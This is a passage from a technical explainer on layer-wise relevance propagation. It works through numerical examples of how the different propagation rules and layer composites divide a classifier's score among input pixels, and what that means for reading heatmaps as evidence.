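# Choosing propagation rules in layer-wise relevance propagation, and what the choice does to heatmaps as evidence

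## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute, and what does it leave to the user?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Suppose a network has computed a score for the class "rooster" from a photograph. LRP divides that score among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its relevance. A heatmap shows the relevances as colors, and someone who wants to know why the network output "rooster" looks at where the strong colors fall.

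*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for neural networks and for bag-of-words models, an older type of image classifier. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) traces the idea of passing a prediction backward through a network to earlier work by Landecker and colleagues. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints and noted that more than one formula meets them. Researchers have since added further formulas, so LRP is now a family of propagation rules from which the user has to choose.

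### From pixels to a score

A feed-forward image classifier is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. Every neuron holds one number, its activation. To get it, the network multiplies the activations in the layer below by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and sets the result to zero if it came out negative. This last step goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For a neuron $k$ with inputs $j$,

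$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big).$$

The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. Contributions can be positive or negative, and much of the trouble with LRP comes from neurons that receive plenty of both.

The lower layers are usually convolutional, which means that each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below and that the same weights apply at every position in the image. The upper layers are usually fully connected, so each neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below. The top layer has one neuron per class. Its raw value is called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. VGG-16, a popular network of this type, is too large for anyone to trace its decisions by hand. It has 16 layers and 138 million weights, and it needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of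 224 by 224 pixels, according to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* by Samek, Arras and colleagues.

### From the score back to the pixels

LRP begins after this forward pass. The user picks one logit, and its value becomes the relevance of that output neuron. LRP divides this relevance among the neurons in the layer below that feed the output neuron. The relevance of each neuron in that layer is the sum of the shares it receives, which LRP divides in turn among the neurons that feed it.

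Bach and colleagues draw a toy network with inputs 1, 2 and 3, hidden neurons 4, 5 and 6, and an output neuron 7. The relevance of neuron 7 is the output score, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 each get a part of it. Neuron 4 has connections from inputs 1 and 2 only, so its relevance goes to those two. Neuron 5's relevance goes to all three inputs, and neuron 6's goes to inputs 2 and 3. Input 2 therefore gets three shares, and its relevance is their sum. A deeper network repeats the same splitting and adding through more layers.

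To write this down in general, let $q_{jk}$ be the fraction of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to neuron $j$ in the layer below. Then

$$R_j = \sum_k q_{jk} R_k .$$

A propagation rule is a formula for the fractions $q_{jk}$. The simplest one, LRP-0, makes them proportional to the contributions, $q_{jk} = z_{jk} / \sum_l z_{lk}$, where $l$ runs over the neurons that feed $k$. A neuron with a negative contribution can get a negative fraction.

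The main constraint on the fractions is conservation. For each neuron $k$ they have to add up to 1, and if they do, every layer has the same total relevance, from the logit down to the pixels:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i .$$

Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current entering at one end equals the total current leaving at the other.

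In practice the equality is often approximate. Bach and colleagues show that if the denominator includes the bias $b_k$, a neuron with total input $z_k$ passes down only a fraction $1 - b_k/z_k$ of its relevance. With a total input of 2 and a bias of 0.5, a quarter of the relevance is lost. Some rules also lose relevance by design. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) sorts the rules by whether their fractions sum to one. It finds that the fractions do for most rules, but not for LRP-epsilon, which adds a small term to the denominator for numerical stability.

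### Why conservation settles so little

Suppose a classifier adds two contributions, +3 from one pixel and −1 from another, for a score of 2. Relevances of 3 and −1 conserve the score because they sum to it, but so do 1 and 1, or −10 and 12. Bach and colleagues show this with two formulas for a linear classifier. The first splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives 1.5 and 0.5 here, so both pixels appear as evidence for the class. The second gives each pixel its own signed contribution plus an equal share of the bias, so the second pixel appears as evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues find the second formula more plausible for many problems, but not because of conservation, which both formulas satisfy.

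The number of relevance shares that conservation leaves undetermined grows quickly with the size of the network. One network in the 2015 paper, a small one for handwritten digits, has 784 input pixels and 400 neurons in its first hidden layer, each connected to every pixel. For each of those neurons, conservation gives only one equation for 784 unknown shares.

For a linear model, most people would accept the inputs' signed contributions as the correct attribution of the output. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* introduces LRP as a generalization of that case, but a nonlinear function may have no such attribution. Samek and colleagues mention the function $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, in which the two inputs matter only jointly. With $x = 2$ and $y = 3$ the output is 6, and it is hard to say how much of the 6 to attribute to $x$.

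Gradient times input, a simpler method that serves as a common point of comparison for LRP, is instructive here. It sets

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i ,$$

the derivative of the output with respect to a feature, multiplied by the feature's value. In the product example both inputs get 6, and the total is 12, twice the output. In a ReLU network without biases, however, the relevances do add up to the output. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $t$ multiplies the output by $t$ too, so $f(tx) = t f(x)$, and differentiating both sides at $t = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i = f(x)$. Conservation thus holds for a method that needs no choice of propagation rules at all, and it cannot by itself be a reason to prefer one LRP heatmap over another.

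Further constraints narrow the choice of rule somewhat. Bach and colleagues suggest that, when a neuron's relevance and total input are both positive, a larger positive contribution should never receive a smaller share. Their own formulas meet this condition, but they note that it leaves the exact values open. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, likewise write that a good decomposition needs other criteria, such as the ratio of positive to negative scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, notes that certain LRP rules can assign relevance even to a feature on which the output does not depend. Bach and colleagues' 2015 paper leaves the further specification of the rule "to the appreciation of the user".

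### What the user has to choose

Early users mostly chose one rule for the whole network. Bach and colleagues used LRP-0 at every layer to explain their digit classifiers. For a larger network that recognizes objects in photographs, they printed heatmaps from three settings side by side. LRP-epsilon with a small stabilizing term gave the finest grain and the most negative relevance, while a large term gave smoother and more positive heatmaps. A year later Samek and colleagues favored LRP-alpha-beta, a rule that splits positive and negative contributions separately with weights $\alpha$ and $-\beta$, and reported that $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". According to Montavon and colleagues, that setting worked well on a network called CaffeNet, but $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. By 2019, when Montavon, Binder and colleagues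 published their overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, choosing a rule for each layer had become a topic of its own.

A user today has to settle at least the following:

- Which rule each layer gets. An assignment of rules and their parameters to layers is a composite. Pooling layers, which condense a group of activations into one number, need a rule as well. Where the pooling keeps only the largest activation, Bach and colleagues send all the relevance to that winner, whereas Montavon and colleagues describe an alternative that divides it in proportion to the activations.
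- Which values the parameters take. For the stabilizing term in LRP-epsilon, the 2015 paper tried 0.01 and 100, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1. The settings can differ within a single study: *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used LRP-alpha-beta with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in one place and $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in another.
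- Which output to explain. Usually this is the logit of the predicted class, but if the prediction is wrong, the logit of the correct class may be more informative. *What is relevant in a text document?* runs the backward pass separately for each possible class. The choice can reverse the sign of a region. In the digit experiments of 2015, the open top of a handwritten 4 was evidence for "4" and evidence against "9".
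- In what form the network enters the calculation. Engineers commonly merge batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations, into a neighboring layer first. Montavon and colleagues go further and advise users to pick or train networks that suit LRP, with few fully connected layers and with biases that are zero or negative.
- How to turn relevances into a picture. A color image has three values per pixel, and the usual practice is to add their relevances. Then comes the scale. Bach and colleagues divide by the largest absolute relevance in the image, and warn that this can make weak evidence look prominent when the image contains none of the classes; dividing by the maximum over a set of images avoids it. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) scales each map to the 99.5th percentile of the absolute values instead. If a heatmap has what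 Montavon and colleagues call "unaesthetic features", they suggest averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image.

The first item alone allows many combinations. Suppose a user sorts the layers of a network into four groups, perhaps the input layer, the lower convolutions, the upper convolutions and the fully connected layers, and considers five candidate rules for each. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 composites before the user sets any parameters. Choosing a rule separately for each of 16 layers would give about 153 billion. Some rules make sense only in certain layers, so not all of these composites are defensible, but many are.

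They are also quick to try. A heatmap takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, and Samek and colleagues report speeds of hundreds of explanations per second on graphics processors, so the 625 heatmaps of one photograph would take seconds. Yet published experiments often use only one type of rule and a handful of parameter values, according to *EVO-LRP* (2025). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says users should justify the rule they select for each layer. This seems reasonable given how many other rules they could have chosen.

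### What people claim on the strength of a heatmap

People usually publish a heatmap to support a claim about the network, roughly that it relied on these parts of the image for this decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, describes the heatmap as highlighting the regions on which the model relied most. Such claims can matter a good deal because test accuracy alone does not reveal what a network relied on. Samek and colleagues recall a competition-winning model that turned out to recognize horses by a copyright tag in the picture. A network like that can score well on test images with the same tag and fail on images without it.

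Other claims are about degree, such as how much a network relies on the background. Samek and colleagues added up the relevance inside and outside the box around the object for 20 categories of photographs, and concluded that the background mattered little for airplanes and sheep and much more for chairs and sofas. They also found that on pictures of animals, GoogleNet's heatmaps were sparser than CaffeNet's and centered on the face, which they took as a sign that GoogleNet had found a better way to focus on the relevant information.

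Montavon and colleagues report that, in image classification, a nonzero $\beta$ makes heatmaps sparser. Sparseness can therefore come from the network or from the rule, and a reader who has only the heatmap cannot tell which. Using the same rule to compare two networks helps, but another rule might have shown a smaller difference between them.

Experiments can test how much a heatmap depends on the user's choices. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), for instance, keeps the model fixed and always starts from the class logit, so any difference between explanations comes from the rules. It is harder to decide how such dependence affects what the heatmap can show. If another defensible composite would have highlighted different parts of the input, it is unclear how far the first heatmap supports a claim about what the network used.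 It is even less clear if the user chose the composite after seeing which heatmap looked sensible.

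## What does each propagation rule do to the same neuron?

Every propagation rule works on one neuron at a time, so a small example is enough to compare them. The neuron in this example has three inputs, A, B and C, each with activation 1. Their weights are 4, 1 and −1, so their contributions are also 4, 1 and −1. A and B raise the neuron's total input and C lowers it. With no bias, the total is 4, and the neuron has a relevance of 4 to pass down.

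| Rule | A (contribution 4) | B (contribution 1) | C (contribution −1) | Total passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 3.56 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.81 | 0.95 | −0.76 | 4 |
| z-plus | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |
| alpha2-beta1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | −4 | 4 |
| w-squared | 3.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 4 |
| flat | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |

All the rules except LRP-epsilon conserve the relevance, but they distribute it very differently. For example, C, which lowered the neuron's input, gets −4 under alpha2-beta1 and 1.33 under the flat rule. The z-B rule depends on the range of the pixel values, so it has its own example further down.

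As before, $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $q_{jk}$ is the fraction of $k$'s relevance that goes to $j$. The contributions to $k$ add up to $z_k = \sum_l z_{lk}$. A superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero, and a superscript minus replaces positive numbers with zero. The formulas omit biases until later in the section.

### LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon

LRP-0, $q_{jk} = z_{jk}/z_k$, is attractive because it treats positive and negative contributions alike and has no parameter. In the example, the neuron's relevance happens to equal its total input, so each input receives relevance equal to its contribution.

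Applying LRP-0 to every layer of a network of ReLU and max-pooling neurons gives gradient times input. To see why, suppose that a neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, $R_k = a_k g_k$. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the logit and the derivative is 1. An active ReLU neuron has $a_k = z_k$, so the share that goes to $j$ is $(z_{jk}/z_k)\, a_k g_k = a_j w_{jk} g_k$. Adding up the shares gives $a_j \sum_k w_{jk} g_k$, and by the chain rule the sum is the derivative with respect to $a_j$. The same form therefore holds at each lower layer, down to the pixels. LRP-0 has the same weakness as gradients, which in deep networks vary erratically from one input to the next, so Samek and colleagues reserve it for simple functions.

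This rule magnifies relevance when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If C's weight changes from −1 to −4.9, the total input falls to 0.1 and the fractions become 40, 10 and −49. With a relevance of 4 to distribute, A gets 160, B gets 40 and C gets −196, which still add up to 4. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, warn that such magnified values can accumulate in very deep networks until they are hard to represent in the computer's number format.

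When every layer uses LRP-0, a weakly active neuron usually has little relevance, since its relevance is proportional to its activation. A's share is then an ordinary size, 4 times the derivative $g_k$. But if a slight change in the picture pushes the total from 0.1 to just below zero, the neuron switches off and A's share drops to zero. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Olivier Gibaru and Eric Nyiri prove that the size of such a jump depends on the contributions that cancel and not on how little the input changed. On VGG-16, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, and the heatmaps from the other rules they tried by 0.06 to 0.11%.

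LRP-epsilon keeps the denominator away from zero:

$$q_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}.$$

The sign matters because adding +0.5 to a total of −0.5 would cause the division by zero that the rule is meant to avoid.

The added term absorbs a share $\varepsilon / (|z_k| + \varepsilon)$ of the neuron's relevance. With ε = 0.5, that is 0.44 out of 4 in the table, or 11%. The neuron with a total of 0.1 loses 83%, and one with a total of 100 would lose half a percent. LRP-epsilon keeps the proportions among A, B and C at 4 to 1 to −1, so it does not change which inputs of a given neuron look important. It reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose contributions are weak or cancel out. Samek and colleagues describe the effect as sparsification, and it usually makes the heatmap less noisy.

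The losses accumulate from layer to layer. A loss of 11% in each of ten layers would leave 31% of the original relevance. The loss also depends on the scale of the neuron's activation, which can change without changing what the network computes. Multiplying the three weights by 10 and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output the same for every image, but it raises the total input to 40, so ε = 0.5 absorbs 1.2% of the relevance instead of 11%. A value of ε from one network therefore means little in another, or even in another layer of the same network.

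### The z-plus rule and LRP-gamma

The z-plus rule avoids cancellation by leaving the negative contributions out:

$$q_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_l z_{lk}^+}.$$

All fractions lie between 0 and 1, so no input receives more relevance than the neuron has, and a positive output gives a heatmap without negative relevance. In the example, the positive contributions add up to 5, but the neuron's relevance is only 4. A and B therefore each receive four fifths of their contributions, and C's only effect is to reduce both by this same factor.

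C gets zero, the same as an input with no connection to the neuron. Montavon and colleagues read a zero under this rule as "irrelevant", but removing C would raise the neuron's total input from 4 to 5. A z-plus heatmap cannot show that part of the image counted against the class, so a lack of counterevidence in the heatmap is not evidence that the photograph contains none.

LRP-gamma, which Samek and colleagues trace to the 2019 overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, favors positive weights without discarding the negative ones:

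$$q_{jk} = \frac{a_j \,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l \,(w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}.$$

With γ = 0.25, the split uses weights of 5 and 1.25 instead of 4 and 1, and −1 stays as it is. The new total is 5.25, so C gets −4/5.25, or −0.76. When the activations are not negative, strengthening the positive weights also raises the denominator, which makes near-cancellation less harmful. In the neuron with a total of 0.1, the same γ reduces A's relevance from 160 to about 15, which is still far more than the 3.2 it gets under z-plus.

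LRP-gamma is the same as LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows, so γ controls how much counterevidence remains visible. For the neuron in the table, C's relevance is $-4/(4 + 5\gamma)$, which goes from −1 at γ = 0 to −0.44 at γ = 1 and −0.07 at γ = 10, while A and B approach their z-plus values of 3.2 and 0.8.

As γ grows, LRP-gamma approaches the z-plus rule only if the activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. Consider two inputs with activations 1 and −1 and weights 3 and 2, which contribute 3 and −2. Both weights are positive, so LRP-gamma multiplies them by the same factor, and the fractions remain 3 and −2 however large γ is. The z-plus rule gives fractions of 1 and 0. Hidden neurons have both positive and negative activations in real networks such as ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier that Gibaru and Nyiri also tested.

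### LRP-alpha-beta and the relevance of −4

The formula for LRP-alpha-beta is

$$q_{jk} = \alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_l z_{lk}^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_l z_{lk}^-}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \ \beta \ge 0.$$

Both ratios are positive or zero, since the second divides one negative number by another. With β = 0 the formula reduces to z-plus.

Papers write the constraint in two ways. Montavon and colleagues use the form above, while Koenen and Wright and Gibaru and Nyiri require α + β = 1 and add the second term. So α = 2, β = 1 in the first convention is α = 2, β = −1 in the second. Someone who copies β = −1 into software that subtracts the second term gets fractions that add up to 3, and the relevance triples at every layer. The second convention also makes it natural to choose two positive weights, which the first rules out by requiring β ≥ 0. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25,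 C would get a relevance of +1 although it lowered the neuron's input. Gibaru and Nyiri deliberately use two positive weights in one of their variants, where α depends on how active the neuron is.

The alpha2-beta1 rule distributes twice the example neuron's relevance, or 8, among the inputs with positive contributions. A gets 6.4 and B gets 1.6, again a 4 to 1 ratio. The rule also distributes the negative of the neuron's relevance, −4, among the inputs with negative contributions. C is the only such input, so it gets the full −4.

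Because C is the only negative input, its relevance does not depend on the size of its contribution. If C contributed −0.001 and the neuron still had a relevance of 4, C would still get −4. If four inputs contributing −0.25 each replaced C, each would get −1. B and C contribute equally strongly in opposite directions, but C's relevance is two and a half times as large as B's in magnitude, because B splits the positive relevance with A while C receives all the negative relevance. The magnitudes of positive and negative relevances from this rule are therefore not comparable, at least at a single neuron.

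LRP-0 can also be written as an alpha-beta rule whose weights vary from neuron to neuron. For a neuron with total input $z_k$, α is the sum of the positive contributions divided by $z_k$, and β is the absolute sum of the negative ones divided by $z_k$. In the example, α = 1.25 and β = 0.25. LRP-0 and alpha2-beta1 agree exactly when the positive contributions are twice as large as the negative ones. When the negative contributions are weaker, as in the example, alpha2-beta1 gives them more weight than LRP-0 does, and when they are stronger it gives them less. Giving strong negative contributions less weight is the main advantage of alpha2-beta1, since it keeps the fractions bounded when contributions nearly cancel. For the neuron with a total of 0.1, it still gives 6.4, 1.6 and −4.

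So β sets how much negative relevance each neuron produces, whatever the balance of its positive and negative contributions. Montavon and colleagues present this as an advantage, because negative relevance can be "injected into the explanation in a controlled manner". They suggest alpha2-beta1 for users who need negative relevance or find their heatmaps too diffuse. The strength of the blue patches in such a heatmap does not measure how much evidence the network detected against the class.

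The signs become harder to interpret in layers closer to the input. If C is a hidden neuron, the rule passes its relevance of −4 to its own inputs, giving a total of −8 to those that excited C and +4 to those that inhibited it. A pixel can therefore get positive relevance because it suppressed a neuron that would have lowered the score. This can also happen under LRP-0 and LRP-gamma.

Splitting 4 into 8 and −4 also triples the absolute amount of relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri show that over $L$ layers the absolute total can grow by a factor of at most $(\alpha + |\beta|)^L$, which is about 43 million for alpha2-beta1 and 16 layers. Real heatmaps stay far below this bound because much of the relevance cancels when neurons add up their shares. In their experiments on VGG-16, negative relevance made up 20% of the total in the pixels under a repaired version of alpha2-beta1, and 50% under LRP-0.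 The order is reversed in the table, where a third is negative under alpha2-beta1 and a sixth under LRP-0. A single neuron shows how a rule works, but the result can be different after many layers of splitting and adding.

### Rules that ignore the activations

The w-squared rule and the flat rule use

$$q_{jk} = \frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_l w_{lk}^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{jk} = \frac{1}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of inputs of neuron $k$. Neither formula contains the activations, so at a given neuron both rules split relevance in the same proportions for every image.

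Montavon and colleagues give the w-squared rule for the first layer of a network whose inputs can be any real number. For such inputs, zero need not mean that something is absent, so multiplying by the input would be hard to justify. Squaring removes the sign of the weight, so the inputs with weights 1 and −1 both get 0.22 in the table. Each would still get its eighteenth of the relevance if its value were zero and it contributed nothing.

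The flat rule goes further and drops the weights to lower the heatmap's resolution. Samek and colleagues describe how a user can stop the ordinary rules at an intermediate layer and spread each neuron's relevance evenly over its patch of the image. The rule itself makes the heatmap smooth, although the result can look as if the network had responded to an object as a whole. Differences within a patch reflect only how the patches of several neurons overlap. A flat heatmap is unlikely to show a sharp outline, so the absence of one is no evidence that the network ignored outlines.

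### The z-B rule and black pixels

Pixels have a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$. The z-B rule, for the first layer only, measures each pixel against these limits:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}.$$

For a positive weight, the numerator is $w_{ij}(x_i - l_i)$, the weight times the pixel's distance from its lowest possible value. For a negative weight, it is $|w_{ij}|(h_i - x_i)$, which grows as the pixel gets darker. In both cases, the numerator is the difference between the pixel's contribution and the lowest contribution it could have made. This difference is never negative, so the fractions are never negative either.

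Suppose a neuron has two input pixels, one white with value 1 and one black with value 0, and pixel values range from 0 to 1. The weights are 1 and −1, and the neuron has a relevance of 1. Only the white pixel contributes to the neuron's input, so LRP-0 assigns it all the relevance, giving (1, 0). Under z-B, the white pixel's numerator is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The black pixel's numerator is also 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, which is how much the pixel would have lowered the neuron's input if it had been white. The relevances are therefore (0.5, 0.5), so the black pixel counts as evidence.

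It is debatable whether an input with the value 0 should receive relevance. A gap in a handwritten digit can matter as much as a stroke, and LRP-0 cannot give the gap any relevance if the background has the value 0. But users may take a strong color on an empty background to mean that the network detected something there.

LRP-0's result in this example also depends on how the pixels are coded. Engineers often shift pixel values so that their average is near zero. If the range becomes −0.5 to 0.5, the same white and black pixels have the values 0.5 and −0.5. The weights are unchanged, and the neuron's total input is still 1, but LRP-0 now also gives (0.5, 0.5), because the black pixel contributes −0.5 × −1 = 0.5. z-B gives this split both before and after the shift, because it uses only distances from the two limits of the range. In the first layer, z-B therefore removes LRP-0's dependence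 on the arbitrary choice of which pixel value counts as zero.

This rule instead takes the limits of the pixel range as parameters. If a user set the range to −1 to 1 for pixels that run from 0 to 1, the relevances would become 0.67 and 0.33. Montavon and colleagues require only that the range include zero, so both 0 to 1 and −1 to 1 are allowed, though −1 to 1 does not match the data.

### Relevance that goes to biases

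Most neurons in real networks have a bias, and authors differ in how they treat it. Samek and colleagues write the bias as an extra input with activation 1, which gets a share of the relevance like any other input. Montavon and colleagues leave it out of the denominators, so all the relevance goes to the actual inputs.

Adding a bias of 1 to the neuron from the table raises its total input to 5. If its relevance stays at 4 and LRP-0 includes the bias, A gets 3.2, B gets 0.8, C gets −0.8, and the bias gets 0.8. The bias has no inputs, so its share never reaches a pixel. If the user leaves the bias out, A, B and C get 4, 1 and −1 as before. The shares add up to 4 in both cases, but the second calculation credits the inputs with the bias's contribution, which the network would have added for any image.

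A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of −1, the total input is 3, and LRP-0 gives 5.33, 1.33 and −1.33 to the inputs and −1.33 to the bias. The inputs together receive 5.33, more than the 4 the neuron had to pass down. Under z-plus, a negative bias gets nothing because the rule skips negative contributions, so A and B share the 4 as if there were no bias.

These shares can be very large in a full network. Gibaru and Nyiri let every bias in VGG-16 take its share and measured how much of the logit went to the biases. The average was 92% for LRP-0, 16% for z-plus and 32% for their version of alpha2-beta1, so the typical LRP-0 heatmap accounted for only a small part of the score it was supposed to explain. A viewer would not notice this, because the usual color scaling hides the total.

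Koenen and Wright mention DeepLift, a related method, as one way to avoid the problem. DeepLift explains the difference between the outputs for an image and a reference image. The biases are the same in both, so they cancel, but the user has to choose the reference.

### When every contribution has the same sign

The alpha-beta formula assumes that each neuron has contributions of both signs. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that this assumption is missing from the literature on the rule. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the ratio for negative contributions is zero divided by zero. Software usually drops that term, and the remaining fractions add up to α, so with α = 2 the neuron passes down twice the relevance it received. A neuron with only negative contributions passes down −β times its relevance.

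They show the consequence in a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs with values −2 and 1, and a bias that acts as a third input with value 1. These contribute 2, 1 and 1 to one hidden neuron, so its activation is 4. That neuron contributes 8 to the output, and the first input contributes −2 through a direct connection, so the output is 6. A second hidden neuron is inactive and contributes nothing yet.

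At the output neuron, alpha2-beta1 works as intended. The hidden neuron gets 2 × 6 = 12, the first input gets −6 through its direct connection, and the sum is 6. But all the contributions to the hidden neuron are positive, so the textbook rule doubles its 12 to 24 and gives 12, 6 and 6 to the three inputs. After adding the first input's earlier −6, each input has a relevance of 6. The total is 18, three times the output.

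Gibaru and Nyiri propose falling back to z-plus at such a neuron. This splits the hidden neuron's relevance of 12 into 6, 3 and 3. After adding the −6, the three inputs have relevances of 0, 3 and 3, which sum to 6. At a neuron with only negative contributions, the fallback likewise divides the relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, so the fractions add up to 1.

Relevance is conserved again, but how it is divided among the inputs still depends on the rule. On the same network, LRP-0 gives relevances of 2, 2 and 2, and z-plus gives 3, 1.5 and 1.5. All three results add up to 6, but the relevance of the first input is 0, 2 or 3.

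Neurons whose contributions all have the same sign are easy to find. Samek and colleagues note that an average-pooling layer is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so after a ReLU it has no negative contributions. Applying the textbook alpha2-beta1 rule there would double the relevance across the layer. In other layers, counting a negative bias as an input can keep the total relevance unchanged, because the bias receives the missing −β share, but the real inputs still get α times the neuron's relevance.

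The fallback can also make relevances jump abruptly. When the first negative contribution appears at a neuron, however small, the rule switches from z-plus back to alpha2-beta1 and gives that contribution the full −β share. Gibaru and Nyiri demonstrate this by changing two weights in their network so that the output neuron has only positive contributions and a value of 10. The three inputs then have relevances of 6, 2 and 2. A minute increase in the second input activates the inactive hidden neuron, which makes a tiny negative contribution to the output, and the relevances jump to 22, −16 and 4. They still sum to 10, but the second input has gone from mild support for the output to the strongest evidence against it. Under z-plus, the relevances change continuously at the same point.

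## Why use different rules in different layers, and does it help?

A single rule applied to a whole network tends to work poorly. LRP-0 gives noisy heatmaps if the network is deep, while LRP-alpha-beta gives clean heatmaps that look much the same whichever class the user asks about. Composites are meant to avoid both problems by using signed rules such as LRP-0 near the output and rules that favor positive contributions closer to the input.

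### Noise from LRP-0

LRP-0 in a ReLU network equals gradient times input, so it is only as stable as the gradient. The network's output is piecewise linear, meaning that its slope stays constant until a neuron switches on or off and then changes abruptly. Each added layer can divide these pieces further, so their number can grow exponentially with depth. Samek and colleagues call the result gradient shattering, a term they take from Balduzzi and colleagues (2017). Two almost identical images can have very different gradients even though the network gives them almost the same score.

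A function of one variable is enough to show this. Let $T(x)$ rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and fall back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0.5 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. Applying $T$ ten times in a row gives a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces, whose slopes are 1,024 and −1,024 in turn. Now take

$$f(x) = x + \frac{T^{10}(x)}{100},$$

which a network with ten hidden layers of three neurons each can compute. The output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so near $x = 0.5$ most people would attribute roughly 0.5 to the input. But the slope of $f$ is either 11.24 or −9.24, depending on the piece. Just below 0.5, gradient times input is −4.62, and just above 0.5 it is 5.62. The network's biases take up the difference from the output. Between 0 and 1 the sign flips about a thousand times.

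In an image, thousands of pixels can behave like this at once, and the LRP-0 heatmap becomes a scatter of positive and negative dots. The dots correctly describe the gradient, since the slope is −9.24 just below 0.5, but they show how the network responds to changes far smaller than the ones a viewer has in mind.

The last layer of the example network adds only one fold to the zigzag, so the function from the top hidden layer to the output is still simple. This is why LRP-0 does little harm in the top few layers of a network and much more when it is used in every layer. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) found that LRP-0 did noticeably worse on VGG-16, which has 21 layers counting the pooling layers, than on the 13-layer CaffeNet. The paper attributes this to gradient shattering, though it also used different photographs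 for the two networks.

### Clean heatmaps that barely separate classes

The z-plus rule gives every input a fraction between 0 and 1, so passing relevance down through many layers amounts to averaging it repeatedly, which removes most of the noise. The alpha2-beta1 rule also keeps its fractions bounded, and heatmaps from either rule look good.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the drawback with a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which they explain two outputs of VGG-16, "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat". When they use LRP-alpha-beta throughout the network, the two heatmaps mark the same areas. LRP-0 does hardly any better on this picture, and neither do guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, two methods outside the LRP family that also send a signal backward through the network. With a composite, each heatmap highlights the matching animal.

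Someone who saw only the "cat" heatmap from LRP-alpha-beta might well find it convincing, because it highlights the cat. The problem is visible only when that heatmap is compared with one for another class.

The same figure suggests where in the network each rule fails. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the heatmap loses the object when LRP-alpha-beta is used in the upper layers, but using it only in the lower layers is enough to prevent the noise. If they are right, switching rules partway down the network can give one heatmap both LRP-0's separation of classes and LRP-alpha-beta's smoothness.

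### The usual recipe, from output to input

The recipe starts at the output with LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon. Few layers lie above this point, so the gradient is still well behaved, and a signed rule separates neurons that count for a class from those that count against it. LRP-alpha-beta is also a problem here because, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues note, it assumes positive activations, and a logit can be negative.

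Samek and colleagues report that the next rule, LRP-epsilon, works well in the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions. As relevance passes through more layers, more of it comes from neurons whose contributions are weak or nearly cancel, and ε absorbs part of that relevance.

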